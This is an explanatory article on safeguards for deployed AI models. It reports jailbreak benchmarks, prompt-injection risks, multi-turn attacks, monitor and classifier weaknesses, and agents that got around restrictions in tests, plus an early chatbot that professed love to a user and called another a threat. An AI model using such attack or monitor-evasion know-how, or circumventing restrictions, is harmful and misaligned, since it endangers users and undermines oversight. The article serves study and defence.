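# Guardrails on deployed AI systems, and why they weaken once models reach the internet and tools

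## What are guardrails, and in what ways do they fail?

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a deployed AI system from doing something its developer forbids. Many companies call it a "safeguard". Most of these systems are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to answer written requests. People use them through products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers forbid a wide range of actions, from helping with a biological weapon to sending an email without the user's permission. They cannot simply leave out the dangerous abilities, because many are dual-use, meaning that they also have legitimate uses. For example, a model that can find security holes for a program's owner can also find them for an attacker.

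Developers therefore use several layers of guardrails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. The strategy combines measures in training, at deployment and after release, so that the failure of one does less damage.

Each guardrail has to work with requests whose wording may not reveal the sender's intent. A programmer might send "find the security flaws in this code" the night before a release, and so might someone who has stolen the code.

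### From the request to the answer

When a request goes to a chatbot, which can only write back, the first check is on the person making it. The developer has the account, its history and sometimes a verified identity, and can refuse access or vary what the account may do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes staged access, in which vetted security workers get a more permissive configuration named Daybreak Blue. On test requests for a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. But an account check cannot show what a vetted person will do next or whether someone has stolen the login. It is also less effective against a user who spreads harmless-looking steps over several accounts.

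The next guardrail is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. It might tell the model to ask whose code this is. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the chat product's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their own products. But a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and a user can try to argue the model out of it.

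An input classifier then checks the request. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that developers train on examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges. It returns a score, and the product blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes in its description of the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5:

- prohibited uses, such as writing malware
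- high-risk dual use, such as developing an exploit (a working method of attack)
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find
- benign uses, such as repairing a known bug

The code request belongs to the second or third class, depending on how obscure the flaws are. According to Anthropic, whether work in the high-risk class is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. You can seldom tell either from the text of a request, so developers rely on proxies. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reads the Opus 5 card as permitting flaw-finding in source code at every access level while blocking it on compiled programs. Presumably someone who has the source code is more likely to own it, although plenty of source code is public.

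Input classifiers also miss requests that are split into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question through a long, harmless text for the model to reassemble.

If the request gets through, the model itself may decline. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests and rewards refusals or safe partial answers. The developer also includes harmless requests that resemble them, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything that sounds alarming. The model can use the whole conversation and usually understands the code better than any classifier, so it can explain a flaw without writing the attack. However, this training only gives the model a tendency to refuse, which can change with the wording of a request.

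Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping their intent fixed. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model that anyone can download and alter, answered 12 of the requests in their blunt version and 340 in their indirect version. For 86% of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

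The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic's first version saw only the answer, and attackers got past it with coded language that made sense only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so their production system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

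For the code request, the classifier would probably allow a list of flaws with repairs but might block a finished exploit. It cannot detect harm that depends entirely on what the reader does next, because the owner and the thief would receive the same list.

### The same request with a terminal and the internet

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Given the same sentence and a folder of code, it opens files, looks up documentation online, installs other people's software and runs the program to see whether a suspected flaw is real.

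A model with internet access and tools can take in untrusted text at any step, such as a code comment, a web page or an error message that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Its output is also a command that a computer carries out without a person reviewing it first. Both changes weaken checks built for conversation. An input classifier that screened only the user's opening sentence would miss an instruction that appears in a file forty steps later. An output classifier that is good at recognising dangerous explanations receives a single line of commands instead, and a line that probes the user's own test server may differ from one that probes a stranger's only in the address.

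Tool permissions and the sandbox provide much of the protection here. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. It doesn't depend on judging intent, because without a route to the internet, no command run inside it can reach a stranger's server. Permissions determine what the agent may do outside the sandbox. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe.

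OpenAI also instructs its agents to get the user's approval before steps such as purchases. OpenAI reports that in deliberately difficult simulated workplaces, this policy cut unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 38.0% to 7.4%. These measures don't stop actions that overly broad permissions allow, and sandbox software has flaws of its own.

Monitoring comes last and can draw on the most information, including a whole series of actions, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and the account's earlier conversations. It could therefore detect that one user has asked about flaws in a dozen companies' programs in an evening. It can pause a task or lead to a ban, but it can act too late. OpenAI's monitor for Astra runs alongside the agent's work, and the company warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. For its own internal workloads,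 OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which is slow for a program that acts in seconds. Monitors that rely on the chain of thought also work only if it is revealing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade them under adversarial conditions.

### When layers miss the same things

The case for stacking rests on multiplication. If one layer misses a share p₁ of bad requests, another misses a share p₂, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only p₁ × p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write out the general case for two layers that check the same input:

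both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero when the misses are unrelated and rises as the layers fail on more of the same inputs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for gates on agent actions, using 560 test actions that should be stopped. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence, which puts the correlation ρ at about 0.43. Part of this overlap arises because some cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much. The rules and judge together may not always do as well as they did here. The rules alone missed 52.9% on a set of actions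 outside their intended domain, and nobody in the study was trying to evade them.

Karne found a similar overlap between classifiers and the model they protect. Like the model, the seven monitors in the main test treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway. The best monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only once they were worded more softly. With false alarms held at 1%, blocking a request when either of two monitors flagged it did no better than the best single monitor.

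Cunningham and colleagues report a more encouraging result than Karne's. A probe and an external classifier made less similar errors than two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier improved protection. Both results can be true, since Cunningham and colleagues used recorded jailbreak attempts at Anthropic and Karne used plainly reworded requests. Together, they mean that the number of layers is poor evidence of how much protection a system has.

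### Five kinds of failure

Reports often group together failures that have different causes and remedies, and inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for a user's prompt that tricks a classifier. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the system prompt, and "indirect" for malicious instructions in third-party content. It is clearer to reserve the term for the indirect kind and to identify who did what in each case.

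In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and phrases a forbidden request so that the model or its classifiers let it through. A single universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built with current methods, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find.

The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. For example, an attacker plants a comment in code with instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent that reads it obeys as if the user had asked. Vetting the user doesn't prevent this. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests may not help much either, because opening files and sending messages are routine tasks for it. The agent has to treat what it fetches as information, without following any instructions it contains.

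Sometimes someone entitled to change the system loosens the guardrail. A developer relaxes its policy, a vetted customer receives Daybreak Blue, or the holder of an open-weight model retrains it to stop refusing. OpenAI uses "helpful-only" versions of Astra to test dangerous capabilities. Whether such a change is a failure depends on its consequences, but stronger jailbreak resistance would not have prevented it.

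A guardrail can also be missing by mistake. A company might build a code-checking agent on a bare API without writing safety instructions, or an engineer might leave a network route open in the sandbox. Customers can also overlook gaps that a developer has disclosed. OpenAI's misalignment monitor does not cover Astra in the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

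Finally, an agent can exceed its task without anyone attacking it. An agent asked to find flaws can confirm one by breaking into a live server, and an agent blocked by a restriction can look for a way around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a route to severe harm separate from misuse by a malicious user. In the company's tests, in office-like environments with the outer guardrails off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes. A real incident can combine several of these failures, for instance when an agent exceeds its task in a badly configured sandbox.

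### What the measures measure

Three measures recur in the evidence on guardrails. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get past a guardrail that succeed. Over-blocking means refusing or blocking harmless requests, errors that engineers also call false positives. A system that refused everything would be useless, even though it would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests and an attack success rate of zero.

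Real systems show a milder version of the same tradeoff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, found that the guarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Anthropic reports that in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold necessarily has this effect, and Anthropic sometimes does it deliberately, blocking a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

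A high refusal rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate either, because test sets tend to state harmful requests more plainly than attackers do. Karne's model refused 98% of the blunt requests but only 47% of the indirect versions.

Attack success depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that one kind of prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without extra guardrails, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A success rate therefore means almost nothing without the number of attempts. It also doesn't measure how useful the forbidden answer was. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreak techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science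 questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

Over-blocking depends just as heavily on where one measures it. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's system, raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of ordinary conversations, and the 2026 version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in Anthropic's own trial. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven guardrails on a small, older model and measured a false-refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% expected from each layer's separate rate. The low production figures are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about anything near the forbidden subjects. A biologist or security engineer who works close to those subjects every day can face a far higher rate from the same classifier.

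## How well do guardrails hold on released chatbots?

A chatbot without tools is the simplest case for a guardrail, because the developer only has to control what the model writes. Even so, guardrails hold much better on some models than on others. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two.

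### The same attacks on four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team developed a few itself. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority, encoded text and fixed follow-up messages. An attack usually combines several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500.

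The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests make their harmful aim plain. The other half are technical questions with little legitimate use for anyone, so answering one is a failure even if the question seems innocent.

Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. They counted an answer as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

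| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, although the expert had not tailored them to any model.

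The costs are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would pay in usage fees. This attacker draws attacks at random, tries each on eight requests, and pays for a full check on about 100 only when the first results look promising. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × average attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

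The correction raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. No attacks succeeded against Fable 5 or Sol, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the cost. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks in the pool could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The $14,000 figure is based on this kind of upper limit. It applies to someone searching this pool at random, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

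The subject made a large difference too. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two weak ones. For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost in the other subjects ranged from $102 for chemical threats to $206 for cyberattacks. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology against the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other subjects, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. FAR.AI was less careful in its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), writing that $58 was enough to extract harmful information in every subject. It also put the cost for cyberattacks at $24, which doesn't match the full report.

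Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. The objection is reasonable, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Developers are only beginning to agree on a scale for severity. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity guardrails.

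Errors in the automated grading probably made the weak models look slightly better than they were. The graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers judged successful and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The ranking also does not account for over-blocking. *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December, scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

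The main gap in FAR.AI's test is that it used only static attacks. The software sent a prepared prompt, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, and never changed its approach in response to a refusal. In a dynamic attack, a program keeps rewriting the prompt based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol therefore show that common, ready-made attacks did not work reliably, but not how the models would hold up against someone who adapts.

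### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a red team of attackers who adapt their methods. The team works with companies to find holes in their guardrails before others do, and measures how long this takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails. Developers therefore cannot count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse, although jailbreaks did so in tests by Cunningham and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.

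But the time needed to break a model's guardrails had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The 40-fold figure comes from only one pair of models, and from a subject in which companies have invested heavily. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A company can therefore truthfully report strong guardrails while users post harmful answers from the same model within hours of its release, because the report and the posts often concern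 different subjects.

This is partly because companies train some classifiers to detect only one kind of misuse. AISI adds that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, since a strict classifier then blocks less legitimate work. That would make cybersecurity hard to defend, because many requests have both harmless and harmful uses.

Resistance also varied widely between companies, with Davies saying that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. He attributed the gap mainly to investment in guardrails, and the evidence for that is fairly good. AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attack. The science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so greater capability alone probably won't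 make models resist jailbreaks.

AISI has continued to break well-defended systems since that report. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI later excluded this and other dynamic methods from its test. AISI's red team also needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, which suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology at some companies. The comparison is loose because the models and requests were different.

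Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies said. They depend on who is attacking and what that person already knows. They also don't measure how long a jailbreak keeps working. AISI reports its findings to the developers and works with them on fixes, so an attack that took seven hours to build may work only briefly.

### When software adapts the attack

An AI model can now carry out adaptive attacks in place of a person. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an uncensored open-weight model to attack three Anthropic models. The study first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later version added Fable 5.1. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects including hate speech, fraud, malware and child safety. Judge models from five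 companies reviewed the apparent successes, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed.

The attacks fell into four classes. The first disguised the request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it. The second rewrote the request once to make it persuasive, without feedback from the target. The third rewrote the prompt repeatedly in response to refusals. The fourth and most elaborate was a tree search, which develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the least promising.

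Fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, which fits the low rates for fixed disguises. But Franco still collected 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5.

These results are compatible because the tests used different methods. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would work on most requests in a dangerous subject. Franco's software wrote new attacks for each request, across a much wider range of harms. A universal jailbreak would most benefit someone planning a long project with a biological or chemical weapon, who would need many answers, while someone who wants one abusive message needs only one attack to succeed.

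Franco combined the results of the two kinds of attack used on all three models, and the newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. The attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. The success rate of a single persuasive rewording, the least resource-intensive of the adaptable attacks, rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model in the Fable 5.1 tests, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with the update.

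Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty responses. It responded to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did respond, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Empty responses still protect against misuse, but they may also mean that the system blocks more harmless requests, which Franco did not test.

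The models' weaknesses also vary by type of request, which the averages don't show. Attacks involving phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time with Opus 4.8 but almost never with the two Fable models. For psychological manipulation, the rate on Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. All of these tests used the API without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Franco expects those layers to lower the rates in practice. However, the study may have missed some successful attacks because the judges saw only the answers that an initial scoring model had flagged.

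### Why long conversations matter

Most attackers send a chatbot more than one message. In 2024 Microsoft described Crescendo, a technique that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden answer. Business Standard reports that it could bypass safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges. As with other requests split into pieces, a classifier that checks each message separately may find nothing to block. The model's input also includes its earlier answers, and each new question goes only a little further than the last. An attacker can also learn from a refusal which part of the request to change.

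In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns. They tested 15 closed models, whose parameters are not public, with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
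| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single messages, but over several turns GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Settings also matter. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a request before answering, roughly halved the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast.

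The three Amazon Nova models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones. Nova 2 Lite was among the weaker models on single messages but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15. Conley and Chang do not establish why. The two tests used different attacks, and many of the single prompts were ones the Cisco team had selected because they tended to work. Some of the gap between the columns, in either direction, may therefore come from the choice of attacks rather than the length of the conversation. Good performance on single messages doesn't guarantee good performance over several turns, but these results don't show that longer conversations always weaken a model.

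The absolute rates also need careful interpretation. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and its requests included profanity and specialized advice as well as serious crimes. But the multi-turn rate counts individual attacks, of which there were nearly five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher.

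Guardrails can also weaken in a long conversation, even when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its guardrails work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company was discussing people in distress, who may talk to a chatbot for hours without trying to get around its guardrails. A test of short adversarial prompts would not detect this problem.

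### What 200 attempts add up to

Even a very low success rate can become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a guardrail, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The odds pass 50% after 69 attempts. On these assumptions, a guardrail that blocks 99% of attacks would probably fail within an afternoon against a simple program that automates the attempts.

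Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 200 attempts at a randomly chosen request now produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, because nine in ten requests never work.

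The prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the previous section show a similar effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight, but the measured rate was no higher than that after 200. Franco also saw returns fall quickly on Fable 5, where more than half of the successful tree searches worked at the first of up to three steps and each later step added fewer successes.

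Learning, however, raises the odds of success. An expert who fails for seven hours learns how the guardrails respond, so the last attempt has a much better chance than the first. Once the expert has a universal jailbreak, most later requests in that subject succeed. An average over all the attempts would therefore overstate the success rate during the search and understate it afterwards.

Account monitoring changes the sum by limiting how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a probability d that the company notices and closes the account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

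p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding, however many times they try. If d is 1%, the chance is about 50%. These detection rates are illustrative, since companies seldom publish real ones. The protection also depends on how hard it is to get another account. If the attacker has five accounts that the company cannot connect, the 17% chance rises to about 60%. This is one reason for identity checks on users who want access to the riskiest capabilities.

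Karne found that monitors and models tend to miss the same requests, so monitoring may also miss the attempts that matter most. Still, a company that reviews conversations later can find a successful jailbreak and fix the weakness for everyone. The published tests mostly leave out these effects. Franco did not model monitoring, and FAR.AI's cost formula does not account for closed accounts, so their figures describe how well a system resists attempts that nobody interrupts.

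### Are guardrails easy to break?

The guardrails on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as they stood in July 2026, could be bypassed in most of the subjects FAR.AI tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching online, though combining them was harder. The $58 cost estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues caution that for anyone else, the estimate is useful only for comparing models.

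Ready-made techniques failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in those same subjects. An attacker who adapts can still get individual harmful answers from Fable 5, especially on less heavily defended subjects such as misinformation. Skilled attackers with enough time have also found universal jailbreaks, and one jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal in 2026. The guardrails on these models seem to increase the skill and time an attacker needs, but they don't make success impossible.

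Many models, however, can be fooled with no special technique. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based group, tested 134 models with 627 requests for help planning an attack. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported in October that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two provisionally passed. The models still refused most of the requests. A user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, while one who claimed to be a safety researcher, a lie that takes no expertise, got one in 16.9%. How easy this makes an attacker's task depends on whether they need one useful answer or reliable help throughout a project.

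An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also take the same request to Grok 4.5, or to an open-weight model that someone has already modified to stop refusing. If several models can give equally useful help with a task, strong guardrails on one of them protect only against people who don't try the others.

Guardrails matter more when the best-defended model can do something harmful that the others cannot. AISI argues that strong guardrails on the most capable models can then delay when the ability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model can find. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly. AISI put the gap between the leading closed and open models at four to eight months in its December 2025 report, so defenders may have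 less than a year.

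## Why do models refuse less when they can search the web or use tools?

A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may answer the same request once it can search the web or use other tools. This happens even when there is no attacker and the model retrieves ordinary web pages with no hidden instructions. The best-supported explanation is that text about a subject makes a model more likely to answer requests about it, including requests it would otherwise refuse. The effect varies greatly between models and is generally smaller in leading commercial models than in small open-weight ones.

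In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web. Within ten days, it had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It had also called Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, a threat to its security. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model and limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. It raised the conversation limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June. Microsoft left search on when it imposed the limit, so the episode is little evidence of whether search contributed to the behavior.

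Some of the first large measurements came from browser agents, which click and type on websites for a user. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o as a chatbot and as a browser agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack success rate when the user asked directly was 12% for the chatbot and 74% for the agent. A set of jailbreaks raised the agent's rate to 100%. The survey also covers a 2025 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a model refused all malicious tasks on its own but failed to refuse 46.6% of them as a web agent.

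GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a browser agent differs from a chatbot in so many ways that we can't tell from these figures what causes the gap. The agent has different instructions, reads web pages, and takes actions, while the chatbot only writes. Later studies changed fewer things at a time.

### Adding a search tool to the same model

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with and without retrieval, which means fetching outside text and giving it to the model as it answers. Four were small open-weight models, and the fifth was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. Each model first answered on its own, then ran as an agent that could search Wikipedia and as two web-search agents built with different software frameworks, Agno and AutoGen. The agents decided whether to search.

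The researchers used two sets of harmful requests and two sets of questions about stereotypes and discrimination. An AI judge scored the answers. The table shows refusal rates for 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, one of the two harmful-request sets. The last column shows the rates for versions of the open-weight models that other people had altered to remove their refusals.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) | Altered model, no retrieval |
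|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% | – |

Every model refused less with retrieval. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the Agno web agent. But the AutoGen agent, which used the same model and search engine, refused 82% of the time. The software and instructions around a model can therefore greatly affect how much search lowers its refusal rate.

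On XSTest, most of the drop in refusals had already happened with access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access broadens to the open web. Llama and GPT-4o-mini refused at least as often with web search as with Wikipedia. A separate experiment with Llama also fits an early drop better than a steady decline. Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in its refusals, and further searches with more documents made only a small difference. Better search results didn't restore the refusals.

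Retrieval also raised Llama's average accuracy score on a set of questions about Wikipedia content from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. Developers therefore can't easily solve the problem by removing the search tool.

### Two claims that go further than the results

Yu and colleagues write in their summary that agents built on ordinary models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval", where "uncensored" means the altered versions. For refusals, this comes largely from the bias tests. The four open-weight models, each run as three kinds of agent, give 24 comparisons on the two bias tests and 24 on the two harm tests. The agent refused less than the altered model in 14 of the bias comparisons and in none of the harm comparisons.

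The bias comparisons are also less alarming than they sound. The alteration had hardly worked on some models. Mistral's altered version still refused 93% of one set of bias questions, compared with 95% for the original, so an agent needed only a small drop in refusals to fall below it. Many of the questions also have reasonable answers. The researchers had reworded them for web search, asking, for example, whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent that finds employment statistics has good reason to answer, so a lower refusal rate on such questions is not the same kind of failure as helping with a fraud. Yu and colleagues also scored the answers for stereotyping, though, and those scores generally worsened with retrieval.

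One additional experiment does support the claim about harmful requests. In the second harm test, SafeArena, Llama refused 36% of requests when it retrieved text by similarity of meaning, a common method in company search systems. The altered Llama refused 54% without retrieval. The experiment covered only one small model, but it shows that the retrieval method matters.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that safety prompts fail. Their prompts told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. This raised the refusal rate in 50 of 60 comparisons. The average refusal rates across the five models and three agents were as follows:

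| Harm test | No retrieval | Agent | Agent with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| SafeArena | 84% | 61% | 73% |

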